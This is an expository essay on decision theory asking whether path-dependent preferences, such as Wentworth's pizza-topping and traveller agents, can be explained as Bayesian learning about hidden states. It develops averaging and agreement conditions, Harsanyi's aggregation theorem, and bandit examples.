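# Can history-dependent preferences be explained as learning about hidden states?

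## The question and the ideas it needs

A preference is history-dependent, or path-dependent, when an agent ranks the same options differently after different pasts. For example, a diner who ordered curry every week last year now avoids it, and an investor who has lived through a crash turns down shares at a price she once thought cheap. Textbook decision theory describes an agent by one utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. In the theory's simplest form, that number does not depend on what came before. Theorists have found several ways to account for the effect of the past. The simplest keeps the utility function fixed and assumes that the agent has learned something. On this account, the diner has always wanted a good dinner, but her beliefs about which dishes will provide one have changed.

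Three toy agents show how far that explanation might apply. Two come from *Why Subagents?* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong by John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents. A reader proposed the third in the comments.

The reader's agent starts with no preference among pizza toppings. Whenever it tries a topping, it finds that it dislikes that topping, and from then on it prefers every untried topping to any it has tried. For example, after getting mushroom it wants pepperoni, but once it has pepperoni it does not want to go back to mushroom.

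Wentworth's own pizza-eater has more settled preferences. It prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and both together to either alone. If it has only one of the two toppings, it won't swap it for the other.

The last agent prefers New York to Boston if it has just come from Washington, and Boston to New York if it has just come from Philadelphia.

The usual reason for calling odd preferences irrational is that they are cyclic. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with its original item and less money. The topping-trying agent stops when it runs out of toppings, and the topping-keeping agent declines the first offer, so neither loses money this way.

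Wentworth replied to the reader that the topping-trying agent had clearly gained information about each topping, an interpretation that still has to pass some tests. He then asked more broadly, "can we just model all path-dependent preferences by introducing uncertainty?" If not, he wanted to know which ones we can model this way, and when a committee or market containing many utility functions can count as a single agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. He suspected that markets would be counterexamples to the general claim, though he knew of special cases in which they would not be, and he guessed that a neat criterion separates the two kinds of case.

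### Preferences, histories and beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* starts from weak preference, which means that the agent holds A to be at least as good as B. Strict preference is weak preference in one direction only, and indifference is weak preference in both. Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent will swap back and forth as long as swapping is free, while the topping-keeping agent will not swap at all. A follow-up post, *Why Not Subagents?*, shows that treating the two alike leads to a contradiction. An agent may prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have no preference between anchovy and either of them. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore the same utility as each other, which contradicts the agent's preference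 for pepperoni.

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Expected utility theory holds that an agent ranks lotteries by this number, or ought to.

A history is everything the agent has chosen, received and observed up to now. *History-dependent Preferences* (Dolgopolov, Karos and Lehrer, 2026) records only the sequence of past choices, and lets the agent compare, for example, coffee after one sequence with tea after another. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) also records the observable state of the world at each date, and lets the agent compare the same plan for the future after a traumatic past and after an elating one. Choices can't reveal these comparisons between different histories,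 because the agent can only choose among futures that follow the history she actually has.

In the learning account, a hidden state is a fact that the agent does not know and that affects the value of its options. A signal is an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis about the hidden state is its old probability times the probability of the signal under that hypothesis, divided by the total probability of the signal under all the hypotheses.

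Suppose a new restaurant is either good or bad, and a diner thinks the two equally likely. A good restaurant serves a tasty meal 80 percent of the time, a bad one 30 percent. A tasty meal is worth 1 to her and a dull meal 0, and the canteen next door offers a dependable 0.5. Before her first visit the restaurant's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so she prefers it to the canteen. She goes, and the meal is dull. A good restaurant had a 20 percent chance of producing that meal and a bad one 70 percent, so

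P(good | dull meal) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 0.22

The restaurant is now worth about 0.41 to her, so she prefers the canteen. A tasty meal would have raised the probability to about 0.73 and the restaurant's worth to about 0.66. Her ranking depends on her past, even though the value she places on a tasty meal stays at 1.

In general, if u(a, θ) is the utility of option a when the hidden state is θ, the option's value after history h is the sum, over every possible θ, of P(θ | h) × u(a, θ). The learning account is a substantive claim because it lets history affect this value only through P.

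The hidden state may change over time. In one of Haskell's examples, the world moves between a good regime and a bad one, and the agent first works out how likely a switch is and then applies Bayes' rule to what it sees. Suppose that each month a good restaurant has a 10 percent chance of turning bad, and a bad one has the same chance of turning good. If a diner thinks after a tasty meal that the restaurant is good with probability 0.73, then a month later, without eating there again, the diner will put that probability at 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 0.68. Haskell also lets the agent's model of the regimes be wrong, so a learning account can fit an agent even when the regimes it is learning about do not exist.

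### Two meanings of "hidden"

*Why Subagents?* uses the phrase "hidden state" for internal variables that change in response to a system's choices. Its main example is a market, whose overall demand depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders. The same market can therefore hold different portfolios at the same prices, depending on which traders have grown rich. In the comments, though, the phrase also refers to what the agent that tries toppings has learned about them.

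Unlike the diner, who does not know whether the restaurant is good, every trader may know her own balance exactly. The market's behaviour will still depend on its past, because the balances have changed. The distribution of wealth is an internal state, a condition of the agent or group that an outside observer does not see. Wentworth defines internal states a little differently. He counts wealth as internal because the market cannot choose it. Nobody can offer the market a different distribution of wealth in a trade, even if anyone can look the distribution up.

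The confusion is partly natural because a belief is also an internal state. No observer can see the diner's belief of 0.22. Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues (2014), in *A Theory of Subjective Learning*, study a person in the same position, who learns about the world from information the analyst does not see. They recover that information from her choices among menus, using the fact that people who expect to learn more place more value on keeping their options open.

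So the learning account claims that an internal state works as a belief about a hidden one. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) make this claim precise in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They begin with a machine that receives inputs and moves between internal states by a fixed rule, possibly with some randomness. An interpretation assigns each internal state a probability distribution over a hidden variable and includes a model of how that variable changes and produces the inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, after every input the model allows, the distribution assigned to the machine's new state is the one Bayes' rule would give.

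One of their examples is a counter that stores only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails it has received. The hidden variable is which of two coins produces the flips, one that lands heads 70 percent of the time or one that does so 30 percent of the time. Each surplus head multiplies the odds on the first coin by 7/3, so if the odds start equal, a surplus of two makes them 49 to 9. The counter qualifies as a reasoner because these odds can be calculated by Bayes' rule from the starting odds and the difference alone.

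The machine is also just a counter. Virgo and colleagues note that every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which it has nothing unknown to learn about, and that a machine may have several interpretations that are not equivalent. Its internal workings do not determine which is correct. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) likewise describes many interpretations of one system as the normal case. Some non-trivial interpretations fail the consistency test, however, so the learning account can be wrong. The test covers only beliefs. Explaining preferences also requires one utility function that, together with those beliefs, yields the choices.

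### Splitting states

We can remove path dependence from any description of an agent by splitting in two each state where later preferences depend on how the agent got there, and repeating this until no such state remains. Wentworth does this for the traveller, splitting "New York" into "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia". Both states are the same place on a map, but preferences no longer depend on the route because each state already includes it.

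The drawback is the number of states required. Wentworth estimated that the agent that tries toppings needs about n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ states for n toppings, one for each combination of the topping it has now and the set of others it might have tried. That is 12 states for three toppings and 5,120 for ten.

The recipe always works, because at worst each complete history can be its own state. Haskell starts there and merges histories that don't need separate states. Two histories may share a state if the observable world is the same at the end of both, the agent gives each future plan the same value after either, and both conditions still hold when the same continuation is added to each history. Merging every such pair gives the smallest state that still supports step-by-step evaluation. This can greatly reduce the number of states. An agent could try some or all of ten toppings, once each, in 9,864,100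 different orders, but the topping-trying agent's later preferences depend only on which toppings it has tried and which it has now, so the 5,120 states are enough.

The translation also works in reverse. The forum post *How path dependent are human values* notes that one can rewrite any model with unseen variables as a model without them, in which everything depends on the path. For example, in the theory of property that goes back to Locke, who rightfully owns a house depends on the whole chain of past transfers, but in practice a register records the current owner. "Depends on the past" and "depends on an unseen present state" describe the same behaviour, and switching from one description to the other adds no information about the agent.

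Philosophers have discussed a closely related problem. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome imagines Maurice, whose preferences form a cycle: he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, so "home" is really two outcomes. Separating them removes the cycle and gives a consistent order, from most to least preferred: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering. Broome worries that if any difference between outcomes can justify such a split, every cycle can be removed this way, and requiring consistent preferences rules out nothing. He proposed counting two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and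 Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that standard decision theory assumes a description that captures what matters to the agent and does not address whether that description is legitimate.

The same holds for the traveller. Wentworth defends the ban on cycles as a severe constraint, and it is one if the states are fixed in advance. But if states can be split freely, even an agent that goes round a circle and then stops has no true cycle, as he notes, because its memory of the lap puts it in a new state. A split state labelled "coming from Philadelphia" might stand for something the traveller heard there, a mood, or the terms of a ticket. The diagram is the same in all three cases, but only the first would be learning.

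### Four explanations

A ranking may change because of learning in the sense just defined, which means the history changes P(θ | h) but not u(a, θ).

Alternatively, the agent may have a preference over whole histories, meaning a fixed ranking of complete sequences in which the worth of a later item depends on the earlier ones. A diner planning her week on Sunday puts soup on Wednesday because she knows that by then she will have had curry twice. She doesn't expect to learn anything about curry. Dolgopolov and colleagues study the patterns that satiation and familiarity produce, such as a song that improves over the first few hearings and then grows dull. They hold, citing earlier work by Read and Loewenstein, that uncertainty and the search for information cannot fully explain the taste for variety. In their basic model, an option's appeal depends only on each option's share of the history.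 Doubling a history therefore changes nothing in the model, although it would change a Bayesian's beliefs. In the restaurant example, a second tasty meal raises the diner's belief from 0.73 to about 0.88. Their model covers only preferences of the moment, so it leaves open whether the agent foresaw the change and planned for it.

Taste change is a change in the utility function itself. A diner sincerely plans to eat curry every day for a week. If she no longer wants it by Wednesday, though she has learned nothing about the food, her taste has changed. In a group, a shift of money or votes from one member to another can look exactly like taste change from outside, even if no member's tastes have changed. To separate taste from belief, Haskell divides an agent's memory into a part that governs prediction and the evaluation of risk and a part that governs present utility and patience, but this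 requires extra assumptions. Without them, observed behaviour may not reveal whether a given piece of memory works through beliefs, tastes or both.

Selection can make choices appear to depend on history without any change in the agent. Suppose that half of a restaurant's customers choose the spicy dish nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten, regardless of what they ate before. Of the customers who chose it on Monday, 82 percent will choose it on Tuesday, compared with 18 percent of those who did not. Monday's choice has only sorted the customers by tastes they already had, although eating the dish appears to have created a liking for it. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki analyse this effect for agents whose utilities vary randomly over time but with some persistence. Because of this persistence, today's choice gives the observer, rather than the agent, information about tomorrow's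 utility. They also prove that such persistence can generate only certain forms of apparent history dependence, so records of choices can be evidence against selection as the explanation.

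## When a change of preference can be read as learning

In the learning account, a history h affects the value of an option x only through the agent's beliefs:

V(x | h) = Σ P(θ | h) × u(x, θ)

An agent that keeps to this formula and to Bayes' rule can still change its preferences a good deal, but only in certain ways.

### The averaging condition

Suppose the agent expects to receive one of the signals e₁, …, eₙ. By the laws of probability, its present belief in any hidden state is the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the signals that would produce them:

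P(θ) = P(e₁)P(θ | e₁) + … + P(eₙ)P(θ | eₙ)

Multiplying both sides by u(x, θ) and adding over all θ gives the averaging condition:

V(x) = P(e₁)V(x | e₁) + … + P(eₙ)V(x | eₙ)

Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. The diner's valuation of the new restaurant satisfies the condition. Its two possible later values, weighted by the chances of a tasty meal and a dull one, average 0.55 × 0.664 + 0.45 × 0.411 = 0.55, which is what the restaurant was worth to her before the meal.

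So a learner may change her mind in either direction, but she can't expect the worth of an option to her to rise or fall on average. If she knew that the restaurant would be worth at least 0.6 to her after any meal, it would have to be worth at least 0.6 already. If a small change one way is likely, a larger but less likely change the other way must balance it. For example, if there is a 95 percent chance that a nervous passenger's next flight will raise the worth of flying to her by 0.01, there must be a 5 percent chance that it will lower it by 0.19.

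Pramanik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, uses the averaging condition to distinguish learning about a fixed but unknown utility from a real change in preferences. A predictable drift violates the condition and so rules out learning. Meeting the condition doesn't prove learning, however, because a taste that wandered at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, would meet it too. The condition doesn't depend on Bayes' rule. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, derives it for beliefs from coherence over time alone, without assuming any model of how beliefs change.

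The condition requires numerical utilities, but preferences determine a utility function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales. The diner's choices on Monday and Tuesday don't show that her unit was the same on both days, so a test based on preferences alone can use only rankings.

### Why the first action must stay fixed

An obvious candidate for a test of whether a change of preference can be read as learning is that an agent who will prefer x to y whatever it learns should already prefer x to y. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) defends a principle of this kind, that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision. *Desire Reflection*, a blog post from 2008, uses a lottery example to show that this broad version fails even for a perfect Bayesian.

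Mary can buy a ticket for $1, which gives her a 50 percent chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy one, she still has a 0.01 percent chance of winning because of a possible administrative error. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket, she will learn whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will then hope that she didn't buy one, because she would be a dollar better off. Mary knows all this in advance, but she is still right to buy, because her expected gain is $499 if she buys a ticket and about ten cents if she doesn't.

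Buying the ticket changes the probability of the signal. If we compare buying with not buying once Mary knows whether she won, we leave out her main reason for buying, which was to make winning more likely. The test therefore has to hold the first action fixed and compare only the options available after the signal arrives. For example, we can suppose that Mary buys the ticket and ask how she ranks a weekend away and a new bicycle, both before she knows the result and after each possible result.

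### The agreement condition

Suppose an agent thinks it might receive any of several signals after a given first action. Let x and y be later options, which may be lotteries. The agent has a ranking of them after each signal. It also has a present ranking, which shows what it would pick if it took the first action and had to commit now to one option, regardless of the signal.

Under the agreement condition, if the agent would consider x at least as good as y after every signal, it must consider x at least as good as y now. If it would also strictly prefer x to y after at least one signal, it must strictly prefer x to y now.

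For example, a holidaymaker will hear tomorrow whether to expect sun or snow. Her utilities after each forecast are as follows.

| | Beach | City | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a forecast of sun | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After a forecast of snow | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The two rankings of the three holidays are exact opposites, so by themselves they don't rule out any ranking today. But after either forecast she would prefer the city, at 0.6, to a coin toss between the beach and skiing, at 0.5, so she must also prefer the city to the coin toss today. Suppose she now puts the beach first, the city second and skiing last. Someone who thinks sun likely could have this ranking, so a test without lotteries would find no problem. But if she would also take the coin toss over the city, no probability of sun can explain her preferences, because the city is worth 0.6 and the toss 0.5 at every probability.

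The condition is closely related to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. An agent that breaks it can lose money. Suppose the agent holds x, prefers y today, and will prefer x again after any signal. A bookmaker can charge a small fee to swap x for y today and then swap them back tomorrow, leaving the agent with x and less money. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) use this argument to defend a related principle for agents who are unsure how a signal arose.

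Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, discuss a slightly weaker requirement for a single person over time. If you are sure that at some later date you will consider U at least as good as W, you should not strictly prefer W now. They don't consider this a fundamental law of rationality. Someone who expects to turn from Dr Jekyll into Mr Hyde has no reason to defer to Hyde, and someone who expects to forget things may trust her present judgement more. These exceptions count against the principle as a general rule of rationality, but it can still serve as a mark of learning, because neither turning into Hyde nor forgetting is updating by Bayes' rule.

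The weaker requirement implies the averaging condition for anything with a value in fixed units, such as money. Let X be an unknown quantity and E(X) the agent's later estimate of it. Troffaes and Goldstein reproduce Goldstein's proof that the agent must now expect E(X) to have a mean squared error no larger than that of any other quantity it will know by then. One such quantity is E(X) + c, for any constant c. If the agent now expected X − E(X) to have a nonzero average, adding a small constant with the same sign as that average would reduce the expected error. So it must expect the difference to average zero, which makes its present estimate the average of its possible later ones.

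### From agreement to a learning account

If the present ranking and all the later rankings obey expected utility theory, a learning account exists exactly when the agreement condition holds.

Half of this follows from the averaging condition. If x is worth at least as much as y after every signal, then x's weighted average is at least as large as y's. If x is also worth strictly more after some signal with positive probability, its average is strictly larger.

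The other half needs a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about groups of people. Suppose that every member of a society ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the society has a ranking of its own which does so too. Suppose also that the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, and that it strictly prefers any lottery that everyone holds at least as good and someone holds better. *Measure of Morality* (2025) calls these two requirements Pareto indifference and strong Pareto. Then the society's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with positive weights, plus a constant:

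U₀ = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ + c

Harsanyi's theorem is correct, but *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reports a mistake in his proof. Border's *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) describes the problem more mildly, as implicit assumptions that the theorem doesn't need. It replaces the proof with a geometric one based on separating sets with a plane.

1. Write each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. Write a move from one lottery to another as a list d, which shows how much probability each outcome gains or loses. The entries of d add up to zero. A person's gain from the move, U·d, is the sum of each utility times the matching entry of d.
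2. Look for a move from which no member loses and society doesn't gain, and which isn't neutral for all of them. There is none. If some member gained and no one lost, society would have to gain. If the move were neutral for every member, it would have to be neutral for society.
3. By a standard theorem about linear inequalities, a relative of Farkas's lemma, the absence of any such move means that there are positive numbers y₀, …, yₙ for which y₁U₁ + … + yₙUₙ − y₀U₀ is the same for every outcome. Dividing by y₀ and rearranging gives the weighted sum.

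We can replace the society with one agent, and the members with the agent's possible later selves, one for each signal. Harsanyi's two requirements then become the agreement condition, so the agent's present utility function is a positively weighted sum of its later ones.

To turn this sum into a learning account, let the hidden state θᵢ be the fact that signal eᵢ is on its way. Give each θᵢ any positive probability pᵢ, as long as the probabilities add up to 1, and define

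u(x, θᵢ) = wᵢUᵢ(x) / pᵢ

Before the signal arrives, the expected utility of x is the sum of the terms pᵢ × wᵢUᵢ(x)/pᵢ. The probabilities cancel, so the sum equals U₀(x) up to the constant, which doesn't affect the ranking. After eᵢ, Bayes' rule gives θᵢ a probability of 1, so the agent ranks options by wᵢUᵢ/pᵢ, which gives the same order as Uᵢ. A fixed utility function and a single Bayesian update therefore reproduce every ranking.

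This hidden state consists only of which signal is coming. In a real case, it would ideally include more detail, such as the clouds over the mountains and the reliability of forecasts. The proof establishes that some learning account fits, but not that the agent is learning. For example, suppose a pill will make the holidaymaker love either beaches or skiing, with equal probability, and she already ranks holidays by the average of the tastes she might end up with. She passes the test just as she would if she were waiting for a forecast.

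*Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) extends the result to an agent who might learn any of many different facts. The paper starts with the agent's ranking of lotteries given each event. It requires that if A and B can't both occur, and the agent prefers x to y given each of them, then the agent also prefers x to y given "A or B". Together with expected utility theory and two technical conditions, this requirement yields a single prior, updated by Bayes' rule, and a utility function that may depend on the state.

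One of the technical conditions requires enough variety among the rankings, and their example shows why. In terms of states, an option is worth 0 to an agent in state A, 1/2 in state B and 1 in state C. The agent values the option at 1/4 when told the state is A or B, 3/4 when told it is B or C, and 3/8 when told it is A or C. Each value lies between the option's values in the two possible states, so each step looks like learning when taken alone. But the first two values imply equal weights on all three states, while the third implies that A has five-thirds the weight of C, so no single prior produces all three.

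Measured preferences will rarely satisfy the agreement condition exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately when the violation is small, because the size of the violation limits how far the group's utility function can be from a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. An agent that violates the condition slightly is therefore close to one whose preference changes can be explained as learning.

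A more serious gap arises when the agent sees a signal it had thought impossible. *Inertial Updating* (2023) points out that the standard requirement of consistency over time doesn't restrict beliefs after an event with zero probability. The agent can therefore have any preferences at all after such a signal and still meet the requirement.

### Preferences do not fix the beliefs

The proof works for any positive probabilities. Suppose the holidaymaker thinks sun and snow equally likely and has the utilities in the table. Today the beach is worth 0.5 to her, the city 0.6 and skiing 0.5. A second holidaymaker gives sun a probability of 0.9. Her utilities are the first holidaymaker's multiplied by 5/9 after a forecast of sun and by 5 after a forecast of snow. Today the beach is worth 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5 to her, the city 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and skiing 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the same values as for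 the first holidaymaker. The two also rank the options the same way after each forecast, because multiplying utilities by a positive number doesn't change their order.

The second holidaymaker thinks snow is unlikely but cares nine times as much about differences between holidays when it snows. She would make the same choices among these options as the first holidaymaker, both today and tomorrow. *The shape of incomplete preferences* makes the general point that if the scale of utility varies with the state, it affects choice in exactly the same way as belief does.

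The usual remedy is to assume that some outcomes are equally good in every state. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi need to assume this of only two lotteries, one better than the other, to make the probabilities unique. If the holidaymaker values $100 equally in sun and in snow, we can infer from her bets on the weather how likely she thinks each is. But *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls such an assumption arbitrary and untestable, because the scale of an agent's utilities may vary with the state even when its preferences don't reveal this.

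Other economists have looked for more evidence. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983) ask what the agent would prefer if the states had stipulated probabilities. Drèze studied agents who can influence which state occurs. How much an agent will pay to make snow more likely depends on how much better off it would be in snow, regardless of the initial probability of snow. If both holidaymakers have already booked the city, the first has no reason to pay for a greater chance of snow, because the city is worth 0.6 to her in either state. The second would pay, because the city is worth 3 to her in snow and 1/3 in sun.

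An observer can also ask for plans that depend on the signal, such as "the beach if the forecast is sun, and otherwise the city". An agent is dynamically consistent if, once a signal arrives, it makes the choice it had planned for that signal. Noor and Yang prove that an agent whose utility function doesn't depend on the state is dynamically consistent exactly when it updates by Bayes' rule under some view of how the signals arise. In this setting, an observer can infer that view from the agent's choices, because only one view fits them.

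A person's view of how likely each outcome is in each hidden state may be wrong, or may differ from the observer's. Suppose a guidebook claims that good restaurants serve a dull meal 20 percent of the time and bad ones 70 percent. A diner gives the guidebook an even chance of being right. She thinks that if it is wrong, both kinds serve a dull meal 50 percent of the time. Her probability of a dull meal is therefore 0.35 in a good restaurant and 0.6 in a bad one. After a dull meal, her belief that the restaurant is good falls from 0.5 to 0.37, rather than to 0.22, as the guidebook's figures imply. She looks slow to learn to an observer who accepts those figures, but she has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a source she only half trusts.

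Even when people report their beliefs directly, many changes in those beliefs are consistent with Bayesian learning. Noor and Yang cite a result by Shmaya and Yariv (2016) that a set of beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule whenever the earlier belief is a weighted average of the possible later ones, with every weight positive. For example, someone who starts at 0.5 could be a Bayesian if they might end at 0.22 or 0.73, but not if the only possibilities are 0.6 and 0.73, since both are above 0.5.

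### Acts that yield no signal

If the agent can't learn anything from an action, it has only one possible later self. The weighted sum then has a single term, U₀ = w₁U₁ + c, so the agent's ranking after the action must be the same as before it.

This assumes that the agent isn't surprised by its own choice. If it knows its decision rule, it can work out what it will choose, so observing the choice gives it no new information. An agent that doesn't know its rule can learn from its own choices. For example, a woman who finds herself ordering dessert for the third time in a week has learned something about her appetite, even if she already knew everything about the dessert.

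The corollary is useful because many histories consist only of choices. One example is the traveller whose choice between New York and Boston depends on where she has come from. In a learning account, her utility function does not depend on her route, so if she learned nothing on either journey, she would have to rank the two cities the same way after both, but she doesn't. By contrast, a trial purchase or a first taste is an experiment and can yield a signal.

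### The agent that tries toppings

Wentworth thought the agent that turns against every topping it tries had clearly gained information. In one learning account that seems to fit this agent well, each topping is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). The agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 and treats the toppings as independent. Before its first meal, every topping has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between them. If it tries mushroom and finds it bad, mushroom's value falls to 0 while pepperoni's expected value stays at 0.5, so the agent prefers pepperoni from then on.

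But on this account, the agent should like the mushroom half the time, in which case the mushroom would be worth 1 and the agent would refuse to swap it for anything. The mushroom's average value is 0.5 only because this can happen, and in the reader's description it never does. On this account, the probability of five disappointments in a row is 1/32, and of ten in a row about one in a thousand. An observer might start with even odds between this account and the theory that the agent turns against whatever it gets. After five disappointments in a row, that observer would favour the second theory by 32 to 1.

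A more flexible learner could better account for the run of disappointments. Suppose the agent doesn't know what share of toppings are good and initially treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Five disappointments in a row then have a probability of 1/6. After k disappointments, the chance that the next topping is good is 1/(k + 2), so an untried topping is always worth more than a bad one, as the description requires. But its worth falls from 1/3 after one disappointment to 1/7 after five, so the agent should offer less for each new topping. If it pays as much for the sixth as it did for the second, it isn't learning anything about toppings in general.

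Now suppose the agent knows in advance that it will dislike whatever it tries. It eats mushroom first, and can then have more mushroom or switch to pepperoni. Eating mushroom can produce only one signal, after which the agent will prefer pepperoni. The agreement condition then requires that, before the first meal, the agent already prefer pepperoni to more mushroom as the meal that follows mushroom. If it is indifferent between them at that point, the learning account fails.

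An agent like this can still lose money, though not through a cycle of trades. If someone offers it a cent to commit to mushroom for both meals, it accepts, since it is indifferent. If it can then pay ten cents after the first meal to change the second to pepperoni, it does. It is then certain to be nine cents worse off than if it had chosen pepperoni for the second meal at the start.

The learning account could still hold if the agent is wrong about its prospects. This requires the agent to give every new topping an even chance of being one it likes, and to keep believing that the toppings are unrelated however many disappoint it. That is consistent, but an observer can't confirm it from the record of disappointments, because the evidence would have to come from what the agent does after a topping it likes, and it never gets one.

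A taste for variety would explain the behaviour without any learning. An agent with this taste doesn't mind what it eats first, but if it is to have mushroom first, it already wants pepperoni second. It has a preference over whole histories. Its plans match its later choices, so it passes the agreement test and no one can take its nine cents. We can tell it apart from the agent that fails the test by asking, before the first meal, what it would like for the second.

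The other way to avoid the problem is to take "no preference" literally, as the lack of any ranking. The money trap then fails, because an agent that can't compare two options needn't accept a cent to commit itself to one of them. Such an agent also doesn't violate the weaker principle of Troffaes and Goldstein, which forbids only a present preference for the wrong option. But the learning account as defined here gives every option a number from the start, so it would have to be loosened to cover an agent with gaps in its ranking.

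One such version replaces the single prior with a range. Suppose the agent believes only that each topping has between a 30 and a 70 percent chance of being good, and prefers one option to another only if every probability in the range supports the preference. Before the first meal, it can't rank mushroom and pepperoni. If mushroom turns out to be bad, it is worth 0 and pepperoni is worth at least 0.3, so the agent prefers pepperoni. It still can't rank the untried toppings against each other, which fits the reader's description better than indifference does. But the test becomes less definite, because Troffaes and Goldstein find that versions of their principle that are equivalent for agents with exact expectations are not equivalent for agents with a range.

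Even so, the range doesn't help if the agent is certain to be disappointed. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies groups in which both the members and the planner who acts for them may leave some comparisons open. It adds a second condition to the usual Pareto requirement, and together the two imply that if all the members have the same preferences, gaps included, the planner must have those preferences too. An agent with only one possible later self is like a planner for a group of one, so its present ranking must match the later one. It has to rank pepperoni above mushroom for the second meal before tasting either.

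## Experience that the agent chooses for itself

A holidaymaker gets the weather forecast whatever she does, but a diner learns about a restaurant only by eating there. Past choices like the diner's therefore matter to a learner even when they don't change her tastes, because they determine which signals she receives.

Suppose a diner will eat out twice. Her usual restaurant is worth 0.55 a visit, and she knows it. A new restaurant is worth either 1 or 0, with equal chances, and one visit will settle which. If she were eating out only once she would go to the usual place, since the new one has an expected value of 0.5. With two visits ahead of her, she has three plans worth comparing:

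- The usual restaurant twice is worth 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10.
- The usual restaurant and then the new one is worth 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05.
- The new restaurant first, and then whichever is better, is worth 0.5 + (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.55) = 1.275.

If she tries the new restaurant first, she will on average lose 0.05 that evening and gain 0.225 the next. A trial is worth more when she has more visits left. With n visits left, she should try the new restaurant if the usual one is worth less than n/(n + 1) per visit, which is two-thirds for two visits and ten-elevenths for ten.

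Her preferences on the second evening depend on what happened on the first. She prefers the new restaurant if she had a good meal there, and the usual place if she had a bad one. If the new restaurant was closed and she ate at the usual place, she also prefers the usual place, although she still thinks the new one has an even chance of being better.

In that last case she set out for the new restaurant on Monday and chose the usual one on Tuesday, having learned nothing about either in between. Her choices are consistent with the rule that an act without a signal leaves a learner's ranking unchanged. The rule concerns options for a given later date, and her ranking of the two restaurants for Tuesday never changed. She chose differently on Monday because the new restaurant offered some information as well as a meal, and by Tuesday that information was no longer useful.

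The averaging condition also holds. Whichever restaurant she visits first, her later estimates of the new one average 0.5. The value of having a choice between the two rises from 0.55 if she learns nothing to an average of 0.775 if she tries the new one.

### Stopping too early

If the diner's usual restaurant were worth 0.7 a visit and she had only two visits, she would never try the new one, even though it would be better half the time. Her preference would be rational, and she would never learn anything from her own choices that gave her reason to revise it.

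A learner can also go wrong after trying something. Take the earlier choice between the canteen, worth 0.5, and a restaurant whose meals are tasty 80 percent of the time if it is good and 30 percent if it is bad. Suppose the diner will eat out indefinitely and gives each meal nine-tenths of the weight of the one before. If her first three meals at the restaurant are dull, the probability that it is good falls from 0.5 to 0.023. She should then stop going, even if she would learn for certain from a fourth visit whether the restaurant is good. A good restaurant beats the canteen by 0.3 a meal, or 3 over her discounted future, while a bad one would leave her 0.2 worse off for the extra visit. The visit is therefore worth 0.023 × 3 − 0.977 × 0.2, or about −0.13. Since the first three meals at a good restaurant are all dull 0.8 percent of the time, at least that share of diners who try a good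 restaurant will end up permanently preferring the canteen.

Economists call problems of this kind multi-armed bandits, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even a gambler who plays optimally may settle on an inferior machine. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, Fudenberg and He (2026) prove that the gambler's average loss, compared with someone who knew the odds from the start, shrinks to zero as the gambler grows more patient, whatever the true odds are. The proof requires a prior that spreads its probability fairly smoothly over all the possible odds. They also describe a prior that puts a lump of probability on a single exact value, and show that under this prior, for some true odds, every optimal plan stays with an inferior machine forever.

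Learners who ignore the future do worse. Suppose one machine pays out 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, and a gambler tries each once, then always plays whichever has the higher average. If the better machine fails on its first try and the worse one pays, which happens 16 percent of the time, the gambler never goes back, because the worse machine's average will always be above the better machine's zero. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes such failures as typical of this way of playing. They can occur even after many initial tries of each machine, and they also affect Bayesian learners who never experiment.

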